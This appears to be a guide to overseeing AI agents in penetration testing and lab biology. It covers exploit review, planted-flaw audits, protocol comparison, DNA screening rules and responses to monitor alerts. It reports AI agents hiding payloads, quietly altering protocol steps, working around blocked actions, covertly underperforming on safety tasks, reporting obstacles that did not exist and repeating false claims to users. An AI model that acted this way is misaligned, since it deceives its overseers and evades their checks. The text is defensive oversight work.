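Human reviewers miss things too. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which developers often missed a common, easily detected vulnerability, although many found it when told that the code contained one. A related experiment with 150 participants, *Less is More* (2022), tested whether security instructions and checklists help reviewers. Both studied vulnerabilities in code under review rather than functions added to an exploit, so their results can't be used to estimate how often reviewers would miss an added function. They suggest, however,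 that asking a reviewer to "check the code" is too general. The firm should ask the reviewer to match every line that connects to another machine, writes a file or changes an account to one of the three permitted effects.

A reviewer who flags code as malicious should also identify the line responsible. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) treats judging a package and locating the malicious part as separate tasks. If the reviewer is right that the code is malicious but blames the wrong line, the firm could remove harmless code and keep the payload.

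Expert agreement is easier to measure than expert accuracy. Three specialists checked the packages in Guo and colleagues' collection, and all three agreed on 97.4% of them. They also rejected 1,367 packages that earlier collections had listed as malicious. They needed only about 287 hours for 7,787 packages, or little more than two minutes each, because tools had already pointed them to the suspicious lines, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well a person would find an added function without help.

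### Comparing effects in the replica

Reading the code gives the reviewer a prediction of what it will do. Running it in an isolated replica tests that prediction.

The tester first uses the replica without the exploit and records its network connections, new or changed files, database records, and accounts and permissions. The tester needs this baseline because PAY-WEB normally contacts PAY-DB and writes to its own logs all day. The tester then restores the replica to its starting state, installs and runs the exploit, and records the same things. Both sets of recordings have to come from outside PAY-WEB, for example from the firewall and copies of the disk, because a successful exploit can control PAY-WEB's own logs.

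The comparison produces two lists, where a minus sign means "remove these from the list":

*added effects = effects with the exploit − effects without it − specified effects*

*missing effects = specified effects − effects with the exploit*

The first list can reveal a hidden payload, and the second can reveal an exploit that somebody has weakened. For the pay-record exploit, the result might look like this:

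| Observed effect | In the specification? |
|---|---|
| Requests reach PAY-WEB on port 443 from the pt-clerk account | Yes |
| The monthly pay of test employee 9003 rises by £1 | Yes |
| One result file appears in the evidence folder | Yes |
| PAY-WEB tries to connect to an address outside the replica | No |

The specification permits three effects, but the tester has observed four. The lead tester should hold the exploit and keep it off the live PAY-WEB, even though nothing is missing and a tester who only wanted to know whether it works would accept it.

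The replica's firewall blocked the connection, so no data got out. OpenAI's guide recommends recording blocked attempts separately from completed effects, because the two call for different responses. The exploit fails the check whether or not the connection succeeds. The tester also needs to find out whether anyone has already run this version, or an earlier one, somewhere without that firewall.

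Next, the tester removes the component that makes the connection. If the other three effects still occur, the exploit did not need the connection, and the corrected version goes through the whole check again. If the exploit stops working, the agent may have had a legitimate reason for the connection, such as confirming that the attack succeeded. The tester can then ask the agent to confirm success another way, or request an amendment to PT-014 with the address owner's consent. A plausible explanation from the agent does not justify adding a fourth line to the specification.

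Blocking the connection may also have prevented later effects. For example, the exploit might have received new instructions over it. This doesn't matter much if the tester removes the component. If the connection looks deliberate, a malware analyst should examine the original version in a separate replica, where a stand-in server can answer the exploit's requests without any traffic reaching the internet.

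### Rebuilding and reproducing the result

If the exploit has to be compiled, the firm should compile it from the reviewed source and discard the agent's compiled copy. Otherwise the client may receive a different program from the one the reviewer approved.

Software developers use *reproducible builds* for the same purpose. Two people who compile the same source with the same tools and settings should get identical files, which they can confirm by comparing fingerprints. The firm therefore needs a record of the tools and settings. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a date that the compiler inserts, but someone has to find the cause before the firm uses either file. If the exploit is written in a language that isn't compiled, comparing the fingerprints of the reviewed and delivered files is enough.

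A matching build proves only that the program came from that source. If the source contains a payload, both copies will contain it. The check is also weak if both people use tools that the agent installed, so each person needs a clean machine with tools from a trusted supplier.

For an exploit that will run on the live system, a second person should repeat the whole test. They receive the source, the list of dependencies and the specification, and they record the effects in a fresh replica before seeing the first tester's results. This can reveal effects that the first tester missed or wrongly dismissed. It also shows whether the exploit works outside the agent's own machine. A second AI model, preferably from another company, could do this work.

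### Behaviour that appears only outside the replica

A program can behave differently on different computers or dates, so a clean result in the replica doesn't guarantee a clean result on PAY-WEB. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021) concluded that some factors behind malware's behaviour may be visible only to someone who monitors many real computers. Their data came from 5.6 million computers, according to a talk of the same name by Dumitras (2023). A testing firm has no such data, because its exploit may run only once on one live server.

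Making the replica more realistic helps, but nobody knows how realistic it has to be. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) notes that there is no accepted standard for making a test environment resemble a real computer. Malicious packages that check their surroundings before acting were among the hardest to detect for the tools that Guo and colleagues tested. They give the average detection rate as 39.5% in one part of their paper and 51.7% in another.

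Repeated runs help detect behaviour that varies at random. If an effect appears in 20% of runs, ten independent runs have about an 11% chance of missing it, by the formula used earlier for seeded violations. But if the effect depends on something that exists only on the live PAY-WEB, no number of runs in the replica will reveal it.

The reviewer must therefore check the source for every condition that changes what the exploit does, such as a test of the date or the machine's name. Each condition needs a justification connected to the three permitted effects. A short exploit should have few such conditions, which is another reason to insist on short code.

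The tester should also repeat the comparison during the live run. Beforehand, Pellworth can set its firewall to refuse any outgoing connection from PAY-WEB that the application doesn't normally make. If the exploit attempts the fourth effect only on the live server, the firewall will block it and the tester will have a record. The firewall won't stop an added effect inside PAY-WEB, such as a new account, so Pellworth also needs to compare files and accounts before and after the run.

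### Findings missing from the report

A vulnerability report can do harm by omitting a flaw. If the agent finds that any visitor can read pay records but doesn't report it, Pellworth may leave the flaw open for years. Checking for added code won't reveal the omission, and neither will running the agent's other exploits.

The report should therefore list the flaws the agent found and everything it tested, with a result for each item. For PAY-WEB, that means every page and every type of flaw the agent looked for. If the agent leaves out a flaw in the login page, it then has to record either that the page passed or that the page wasn't tested. Someone can check either statement against PAY-WEB's logs.

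The firm can estimate how many flaws the agent missed by having a second tester examine the same replica without seeing the agent's report. Suppose the agent reports 10 flaws, the second tester reports 8, and 6 appear in both reports.

*estimated total = agent's flaws × second tester's flaws ÷ flaws in both = 10 × 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 13*

Together the two reports list 12 different flaws, so about one may remain. This estimate assumes that the testers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low.

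The estimate doesn't show why the agent left out the two flaws that only the second tester reported, but the logs may help explain it. If they show the agent reading test employee 9002's record from the pt-visitor account, which should have no access to pay records, the agent saw evidence of the flaw. If it never opened the page, it probably just missed the flaw.

An agent that sees a flaw and leaves it out of its report may have made an honest mistake. In one of Grabowski and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function that contained a backdoor, decided it was a normal feature without checking where its commands came from, and moved on. The same omission would look suspicious in a client's report. A single omission is a reason to correct the report and recheck similar pages. If the agent repeatedly leaves out serious flaws but reports minor ones, the firm should treat its work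 as possible sabotage.

To test for that pattern, the firm can plant known flaws in the replica and see which ones the agent reports. Someone has to exploit each planted flaw first to confirm that it is real. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed EVMBench, which tests how well AI agents find flaws in blockchain programs, and found at least four supposedly severe flaws that nobody could exploit in practice, so an agent would have been right to leave them out of its report.

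The planted flaws should include serious ones that resemble the application's real weaknesses. An agent that wanted to hide one important flaw could report every minor one and still get an almost perfect score.

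## Checking biology protocols and sequence designs

A laboratory has no replica in which to test a protocol from an AI agent. The only full test is to carry out the protocol with real materials, and any unsafe step may do harm during the test. Results take days or weeks, whereas a tester can run an exploit in a replica of PAY-WEB and list its effects the same evening. A technician or a laboratory robot does the physical work, so the agent's own logs usually end when it hands over the file.

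The laboratory has to check the protocol at several points between receiving the agent's file and finishing the experiment. Many laboratories and DNA suppliers already have checks at these points, but they designed most of these checks to catch careless or malicious people.

### How little a failed experiment proves

Experiments often fail for ordinary reasons, so a bad result says little about sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound protocol fails in 20% of runs and a deliberately weakened one fails in 60%. Suppose also that one protocol in 100 is weakened. By Bayes' rule, each failure multiplies the odds of weakening by 60 ÷ 20, or 3. After three failures in a row:

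*odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ÷ 99, or a chance of about 21%*

If each run takes two weeks, the laboratory needs six weeks to reach a suspicion of one in five. That estimate is too high if the failures share a cause, such as a bad batch of material.

An unrequested change can also add something else without altering the expected result, so a laboratory that tests only for that result would record a success.

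### Checks on the documents

An institutional biosafety committee decides whether an experiment is acceptable and what containment it needs. The committee normally reads a scientist's proposal, perhaps months before an agent writes the working protocol, so it can catch an agent's change only if somebody submits the new version. Some high-risk work also gets periodic review, but a yearly review can come months after the changed protocol has been used in the lab.

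*Comparison with the approved protocol* is the check best suited to this problem, because it catches any recorded difference, however harmless it looks. But agents reword things, so a word-by-word comparison of a 12-step protocol might mark all 12 steps as changed. The laboratory should have the agent deliver each step as separate fields for the material, amount, equipment, setting and duration, which a program can compare with the committee's copy. This works only if the approved version is equally exact, because a program cannot check a setting against "standard conditions". A biologist still has to judge whether a difference matters, and a real improvement should go to the committee as an amendment.

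In *independent recalculation*, a person or program works out every amount from the approved inputs without seeing the agent's figures. This catches wrong amounts, whether accidental or deliberate, but it won't catch a correct calculation for a step that nobody requested. Anthropic's research software, Claude Science, has a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Such a reviewer should take its inputs from the approved protocol, because if it uses the agent's inputs, it can confirm the arithmetic and miss that an input was changed.

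A *sequence design*, a file that specifies a piece of genetic material to make, is harder to compare because the laboratory has asked for something new. Many different designs could meet the request, so there is no approved original. The laboratory can instead specify beforehand what the design must do and its maximum length. A separate tool then predicts what the delivered file would produce, and a biologist accounts for every part of the file, as a code reviewer does with the components of an exploit. Any part without a listed purpose is a reason to hold the order. Predictions about new designs can be wrong, so this check is weaker than comparing two versions of a protocol. The laboratory should also compare fingerprints to confirm that the file it sends to the supplier is the one the biologist reviewed.

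### Checks on orders, materials and machines

*DNA-synthesis screening* is meant to keep dangerous genetic material from people who have no good reason to have it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how suppliers like his own company check orders for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If a supplier finds one, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that screening is not meant to review every experiment.

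An agent's unrequested change would therefore trigger an alarm only if it made the order look dangerous, so a change that spoiled a harmless design would pass. If the laboratory has permission for hazardous work, even a dangerous addition might pass, because the supplier expects such orders from that customer and would find a real institution with a legitimate purpose if it investigated. The content alarm in the earlier penetration-testing example failed for the same reason. Gammack adds that AI-designed sequences can weaken screening, since most systems look for resemblance to known threats.

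A person should check the order against the laboratory's approved list and then place it, because the supplier knows who the customer is but not what the biosafety committee approved.

*Control of materials* exists to prevent theft, loss and use by untrained people. A storekeeper who releases only listed items, in listed amounts, would also catch an agent's plan that needed an unlisted material or much more of a listed one, but would miss a change in how somebody uses the listed materials.

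Limits on automated equipment usually protect the machine and the people near it. Laboratories need further limits when an agent writes the instructions, because a robot will carry out an odd step that a technician might question. The robot should run only methods from a library that the agent can't edit, with a permitted range for each setting, and a person should start each run. The laboratory also needs a record of what the robot or technician actually did to distinguish an agent's change from a mistake made during the work.

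*Staged execution* divides the work at points where the laboratory can stop and measure. The work starts on a small scale, with a harmless stand-in where one exists, and continues only if the results match a prediction written down beforehand. Laboratories do this to limit waste and accidents, but it can also reveal a change that every document check missed, if the change affects something measured at that stage. The extra stages may add weeks to the work.

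### One changed step

Suppose a biosafety committee has approved a 12-step protocol. The agent's version matches it except in step 7, which uses 14 units of a listed material instead of the approved 10. The agent's covering note doesn't mention the change. The storeroom may release up to 20 units per job, and the robot accepts amounts from 5 to 15.

| Check | Does it catch the change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
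| Biosafety review | Not unless somebody submits the new version | The committee approved 10 units before the agent wrote anything |
| Comparison with the approved protocol | Yes | The amount in step 7 is 14 instead of 10 |
| Independent recalculation | Yes, if it starts from the approved inputs | It gives 10 |
| DNA-synthesis screening | No | The change doesn't affect any DNA order |
| Control of materials | No | 14 is below the storeroom's limit of 20 |
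| Robot limits | No | 14 is within the permitted range |
| Staged execution | Perhaps | The extra 4 units might alter a result that the laboratory measures |

Only the comparison and the recalculation are likely to catch the change before work starts. If the laboratory skipped both, it could next catch the change at the first staged result, after somebody had already carried out the altered step.

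The storeroom and robot limits fail because the laboratory set them wide enough for every job. If it set them separately for each protocol, the storekeeper would release 10 units and the robot would reject 14. Setting separate limits would take more work, and scientists would need approval for small adjustments they now make themselves. This is probably worthwhile for hazardous work but excessive for a teaching exercise.

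Other changes would trigger other checks. If step 7 named an unlisted material, the storekeeper should refuse to release it. If the agent altered a DNA file after review, the file's fingerprint would no longer match that of the reviewed version, even if the new version didn't look dangerous to a supplier.

None of this shows whether the agent wrote 14 by mistake or on purpose. As with an exploit, the laboratory should hold the protocol either way.

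### Rules on DNA orders

The United States changed its rules on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a new national screening policy. It applies to anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

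- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with a system that NIST has verified
- verify their customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA inside the laboratory. They must not run any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This firmly limits what an agent could make with such a machine, but the screening is for dangerous sequences, so a harmless sequence that nobody requested would still pass.

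The eight-year records may help an overseer more than the screening does. If a laboratory discovers in March that an agent altered a design in January, the supplier's record shows exactly what it shipped.

The policy takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027. Researchers who break it can lose federal funding for up to five years. Privately funded laboratories are exempt, and NIST's part in the work depends on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports another gap, identified by Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. The policy covers newly sold benchtop machines, but many older ones remain in use. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers, so a laboratory should be careful about assuming that its officer will also have time to read an agent's protocols.

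A Senate bill, S. 3741, would require suppliers to screen orders and customers whether or not the buyer has federal funding. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 29 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, and in mid-November NTI was urging Congress to combine the two.

The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that American conditions for market access may spread screening abroad through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. National rules still leave gaps because customers can order from abroad, and China has about 34% of the world's DNA-synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk.

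Many suppliers follow a common screening protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, but membership is voluntary. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if suppliers meet both targets, they will still be looking for dangerous sequences rather than departures from a customer's approved plan.

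### Rules on high-risk research

U.S. rules on the research itself changed in July. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. Research that might fit this definition needs review by a national independent body before it can receive funding. A review panel of at least five qualified members at the researcher's institution must then check at least once a year that the researcher is following the agreed plan for reducing risk.

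If a funded project may have crossed into the banned category, the lead researcher must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This duty could apply to a change an agent made without being asked, but someone would first have to notice it.

Most of an AI agent's design work falls outside the policy, which doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent in one of the regulated ways, even if a computer produced the design. The laboratory's own checks therefore matter most while the design is still only a computer file.

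Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027, 180 days from 20 July, to issue detailed guidance. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, is keeping potential gain-of-function research paused under its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* until it sets its own requirements. It also proposed a wider biosafety policy on 19 August and took comments until 19 October. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, the proposed policy would replace the guidelines that biosafety committees now use and extend oversight beyond engineered genetic material. Committees could review more protocols under the draft, but they would still depend on someone reporting later changes.

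In Great Britain, the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 require a risk assessment before laboratory work with modified organisms begins. Like American biosafety review, the assessment covers the work that people propose, so a change an agent makes later needs a separate check.

### What AI companies ask of vetted biologists

OpenAI gives biologists wider access through two routes. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate family of biology models with two tiers, Discovery and Research. The table shows both routes as of late November 2026, alongside Anthropic's programme.

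| Access | What it opens | Conditions and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology | General models, for the uses in the approved application | Controls against insider misuse, a named person who oversees access, and notice of misuse within 24 hours |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Discovery | A GPT-5.5 model for everyday work, including interpreting protocols and planning experiments | Its own biological safeguards, and stricter monitoring than Research |
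| OpenAI, Rosalind Research | Versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 for frontier biology | A further review of the organisation, and approved internal users only |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos models | Safeguards designed for professional research, with all others still on |

OpenAI monitors its Research tier, which is for more advanced work, less than its Discovery tier. Its help page doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the company vets Research customers more closely before admitting them. Vetting makes sense as a defence against dishonest users, but it doesn't stop a model from changing a step by itself. A Research customer who relies on OpenAI's monitoring to catch such changes may have less protection than a Discovery customer.

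The conditions for general models have the same emphasis. A customer must have reporting channels for misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a person responsible for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI about unauthorised access, misuse, or any breach of the terms. It isn't clear that a model altering step 7 during an approved project counts as any of these. A laboratory can close this gap by making the person responsible for insider threats also responsible for recording unrequested changes.

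OpenAI's training for its biology models doesn't obviously fill the gap either. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the model receives the same safety training as GPT-5.5, so customers have no particular reason to expect it to follow a protocol more closely than GPT-5.5 does.

Anthropic runs a verification programme and also makes exceptions for individual projects. Its *Rare disease research grants* offers possible exemptions to applicants whose work might trigger the biology classifiers. A small research group could therefore have relaxed safeguards but lack the staff to check an agent's protocols thoroughly.

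### The missing test

Published tests of biology safeguards mostly measure how a model handles dangerous requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* used BioTIER, a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. A model does well if it answers the benign prompts and refuses the high-risk ones, and the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. A system could get a perfect score and still miss the change from 10 units to 14, because 14 units doesn't look dangerous.

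SecureBio also found that, without the safeguards in OpenAI's API, Sol occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers. This matters for tiers that relax such safeguards, but it doesn't show how often a model adds hazardous material the user didn't want, or whether a monitor would catch it.

Judging a monitor requires knowing its miss rate and false-alarm rate for unrequested changes in permitted biology work. OpenAI gives neither rate in its description of the Rosalind tiers and doesn't explain what its monitoring looks for. Until a company publishes these rates, a laboratory should assume that its supplier's monitor will miss a change like the one in step 7.

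A laboratory can test its own reviewer with old, low-risk protocols. A biologist changes one field in each of 30 copies, in ways that would only spoil the result, and mixes them with 30 unchanged copies. Some of the changes should break no numerical limit. The copies should stay in a folder that neither the robot nor the ordering system can read, so that nobody carries out an altered one by mistake. Even if the reviewer catches all 30, its true miss rate could be nearly 10%, and the result would apply only to the kinds of change the biologist made.

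## Deciding what happens after an alert

When a reviewer flags the 14 units in step 7, the laboratory can set the protocol aside until a biologist has checked it. A penetration test allows less time, because the agent may already be using a password it found. Someone has to choose a response within minutes, and the alert is probably false. In the invented tier of 10,000 sessions, only 8 of the scope reviewer's roughly 108 alerts were real.

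Even so, the firm shouldn't wait for proof. Stopping the agent is worthwhile whenever

*odds that the alert is real > cost of an unnecessary stop ÷ harm that a necessary stop prevents*

The odds here are 8 to 100, or 0.08. If an unnecessary stop wastes £200 of a tester's time, stopping on every alert pays off as long as a necessary stop prevents more than £2,500 of harm on average. A breach of a live payroll system could easily cost more than that, but a stray connection inside a replica would not. The firm therefore needs milder responses for minor alerts. Most of these work differently when the customer has ordered something dangerous.

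### Blocking a single action

In a vetted session, the overseer should decide whether to block an action based on its effect, not on whether it contains exploit code, as a misuse classifier would. For example, it should block a login with an account that clause 5 doesn't list and let the other work continue.

The agent may then look for a way around the block. OpenAI tested this in simulated office work by starting each run just after the model had hit a barrier, such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to finish the task some other way in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had left out the system-level controls that might have stopped these attempts.

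Penetration testing makes the problem harder because getting past access-denied errors is the agent's job. The agent may try to get around a refusal from PAY-WEB but must obey one from its overseers, so it has to be able to tell the two apart. OpenAI's automatic reviewer sends the agent a message that gives the verdict and tells it to avoid similar actions. The testing firm's software should do the same and also name the clause. When Sol disobeyed such messages, it mostly retried a similar command. A second attempt to achieve the same blocked effect should therefore end the session, whatever reason the agent gives.

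### Comparing new samples

An overseer who resamples a suspicious exploit should run each version in a fresh replica and compare its effects with the specification, because the version that looks most harmless may be broken or better disguised. The table gives invented results for the exploit that raises test employee 9003's pay.

| Version | Appearance of the code | Specified effects that occur | Added effects |
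|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Short and plain | 3 of 3 | Contacts an outside address |
| Sample A | Long and aggressive | 3 of 3 | None |
| Sample B | Mild | 2 of 3, because the pay doesn't change | None |
| Sample C | Short and plain | 3 of 3 | Contacts an outside address |

Sample A is the only version that meets the specification, even though it looks the most dangerous. It also shows that the exploit can work without the outside connection. If every sample had made the connection, the task still might not have required it, because samples from one model can share a flaw. Sample A still has to pass the full code check before anyone uses it.

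Resampling helps only before an action takes effect, since it can't undo an email that the agent has already sent. It adds little in a laboratory, where staff can't safely test five versions of step 7. The biologist would instead have to compare each version with the approved protocol, and comparing the original alone would have exposed the change.

### Substituting a trusted model's work

In ordinary programming, a trusted model can redo a suspicious step and the customer gets slightly worse code, but in exploit work the trusted model may refuse to redo it.

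A substitute model that tries and fails can do more damage than one that refuses. If a weaker model can't break into PAY-WEB, the firm may report to Pellworth that the server is secure, even though the original agent had found a way in. The firm should record that part of the test as "not completed", never as "no flaw found".

A trusted model can still take over work that needs less skill, such as sorting scan results or removing temporary files. For the exploit itself, a human tester or a published exploit that the firm has already checked is a better substitute. A laboratory often has the best substitute, because the technician can go back to the committee's copy of the protocol.

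### Asking the user

OpenAI's production monitoring of Astra sometimes leaves the decision to the user. The monitor checks whether the agent follows the user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. A penetration test may involve both, so the user should put the authorisation in the conversation. Otherwise the monitor may have only a one-line request to compare with the agent's actions.

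OpenAI said before the launch that ChatGPT and Codex users might have to review a paused action, while tasks on other surfaces, such as the API, would stop. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes narrower coverage. The Responses API and the Chat Completions API in the table are two interfaces that a customer's software can use to call a model.

| Where the agent runs | What happens after a flag |
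|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | The task pauses, and the user may be able to review the findings and continue |
| A mobile device, or any request with zero data retention | The chat may end without a detailed explanation, and the user can't resume it |
| Responses API, with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | The conversation stops, and nobody can resume it |
| Responses API without any of these | The customer can receive an alert, but the system doesn't stop the agent |
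| Chat Completions API | This system doesn't check the request |

The three features in the third row let OpenAI recognise that separate requests belong to one conversation. A firm that builds its own agent could easily leave them out and assume that OpenAI will stop a runaway task. Subscribing to alerts doesn't turn on automatic stopping.

A user who gets the chance to review a pause should compare the findings with what they wanted and with the agent's recent actions. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises leaving the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. This advice suits an honest expert, but a vetted user may lack the knowledge to follow it. For example, an IT administrator may have requested an exploit because they can't write one, so they can't judge whether a suspicious line belongs in it. Asking the agent may not help, because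 in Apollo Research's tests Astra sometimes repeated a false claim when a human asked follow-up questions, or withheld a correction. The user should see the host, account and change from the logs before reading the agent's explanation.

The user may also have a motive to continue. A login with a forbidden password could produce the most impressive finding in the tester's report, and the firm could lose its client or its access if it admits the breach. A dishonest user may have wanted the breach from the start. Any user should therefore be able to stop a task, but only the people named in clause 2 should be able to approve a restart.

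Expert users can notice problems that monitors miss. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's researchers noticed this first, and its monitors did not flag it as misalignment. In a coding test, Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research.

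Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, sees no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that the model treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing them openly. If he is right, it might also underperform on exploit and pathogen work, though this test covered neither. The firm should make it easy for testers to report work that seems oddly poor, even if they can't identify a clause that it breaks.

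### Stopping the task

If monitoring inside OpenAI finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the June alert in the Hugging Face case should have led to a pause unless responders could rule out a violation.

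OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, so an agent could work for an hour, a quarter of one of Pellworth's four-hour sessions, before anyone pauses it. A testing firm with one agent can reasonably pause it first and investigate afterwards. The firm also needs a deadline for reading lower-priority alerts, because in tests that instructed Astra to commit sabotage, OpenAI's production monitoring sometimes gave the sabotage less than top priority.

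Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. OpenAI's production monitor runs while the agent keeps working, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts. An API alert may mark a request as paused, but this doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. The customer's software must stop sending out the agent's commands and must not retry the task automatically. A person should approve any action that is hard to reverse before the agent takes it, as OpenAI also recommends.

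The firm should agree its response rules with Pellworth before the first session, so that nobody has to invent them at 23:00.

| Alert during PT-014 | First response | Who decides | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firewall blocks an unlisted address | Continue, but stop at a second attempt | Lead tester | The lead tester has recorded the cause |
| The agent logs in with a discovered password | Stop and disable its accounts | Head of IT | Pellworth has changed the password and checked PAY-DB |
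| The agent opens a real employee's record | Stop | Head of IT and head of payroll | They know which records it reached |
| The agent contacts an outsider | Stop | Head of IT | The firm has told the outsider what happened |
| An exploit has an added effect in the replica | Hold the exploit and continue other work | Lead tester | A corrected version has passed the whole check |
| The alert gives no reason | Pause | Lead tester | Someone has compared the logs with PT-014 |

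The last rule matters for customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI's alerts to them may arrive without a reason.

### What interruptions cost defenders

OpenAI concedes that its checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks. The time lost depends heavily on whether the work can resume. In the invented tier, checking the scope reviewer's 100 false alerts takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each. If each alert also ends a four-hour session halfway through and the agent has to start again, the firm loses another 200 hours.

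Misuse safeguards cause interruptions too. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic blocks Fable 5 on cyber, biology, chemistry* reports Anthropic's estimate of false positives in fewer than 5% of test sessions, which could still mean hundreds in every 10,000. Vetted customers apply for access partly to avoid these interruptions, which an oversensitive scope monitor would bring back.

An unnecessary stop does the most damage during a real attack, because the intruder keeps working while the defender's agent waits. If half an hour's delay costs £20,000, then by the earlier formula, stopping on every alert is justified only if a necessary stop prevents more than £250,000 of harm. The security team could block only the agent's changes to live systems and let it keep reading logs. The team should also have someone ready to take over the blocked work.

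### An audit budget for 10,000 sessions

Suppose the invented tier represents one month's work. The scope reviewer flagged eight of the ten bad sessions, which leaves two violations among 9,892 unflagged sessions. If a person audits 100 unflagged sessions at random,

*expected violations found = 100 × 2 ÷ 9,892 ≈ 0.02*

The audit takes 25 hours and has about a 2% chance of finding a violation. If repeated monthly, it would find one about every four years. A 50% chance of finding at least one this month would require about 725 hours of auditing. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every violation, which is optimistic for well-hidden sabotage.

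Random audits are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If an update makes the reviewer miss a kind of breach that occurs in 5% of unflagged sessions, 100 random audits have a 99% chance of including one. But if all 100 are clean, there could still be about 300 bad sessions under the 3 ÷ *n* rule. The firm can tell its client that it found no sign of a common failure, but it can't rule out sabotage.

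Choosing sessions by their effects improves the odds. Suppose 500 unflagged sessions involved a discovered password, a message to an outsider or a gap in the logs, and one of the two missed violations is among them. A firm with 100 hours a month might divide them like this:

| Sessions audited | Number | Hours | Expected violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged session | 108 | 27 | 8 |
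| Unflagged, with one of the three features | 200 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Unflagged, chosen at random | 92 | 23 | 0.02 |

The random audits look like poor value, but they can reveal a common problem that the firm left off its list of features.

There may be many more alerts in practice. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks, its monitor flagged 0.063% of the tasks at severity 3 or higher and 13.62% at severity 1 or 2. At those rates, 10,000 tasks would produce about 6 serious flags and 1,362 lesser ones, and checking the lesser ones would take 340 hours. The simulation covered only the last turn of each task, so whole sessions might produce more flags. A firm should read every serious flag and a sample of the others. The sample should include plenty of flags for credential searches, which Astra received more often than Sol despite receiving fewer flags overall.

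Automated review also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Organisations still disagree about how much people should do. MeriTalk (2026) reported that, at a conference in October, a US customs official said a human must always be involved, while an Agriculture Department official doubted that his agency had the resources to involve one at every step. He proposed instead to restrict what agents can do, monitor them continuously and have them report back. In a reduced-safeguard tier, catching the two missed violations would then depend on chance, so the firm should reserve some human hours for auditing unflagged work.

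### Who may read the records

Investigating an alert means opening a transcript, which may contain a working exploit for a flaw that nobody has fixed. On 1 September, OpenAI was still reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra had used in its exploit tests. Anyone who read those transcripts could have learned of the flaws before a fix existed.

The firm should give each reader only what their decision requires. The person who sorts alerts needs the host, account, time and clause. The lead tester and one cleared expert may open the exploit. Pellworth's head of payroll needs to know which records the agent reached, but not how. If the flaw is in software that other companies use, its maker needs a technical description, sent through a secure channel. The system should log every time somebody opens a transcript, and the firm should remove access when the case closes.

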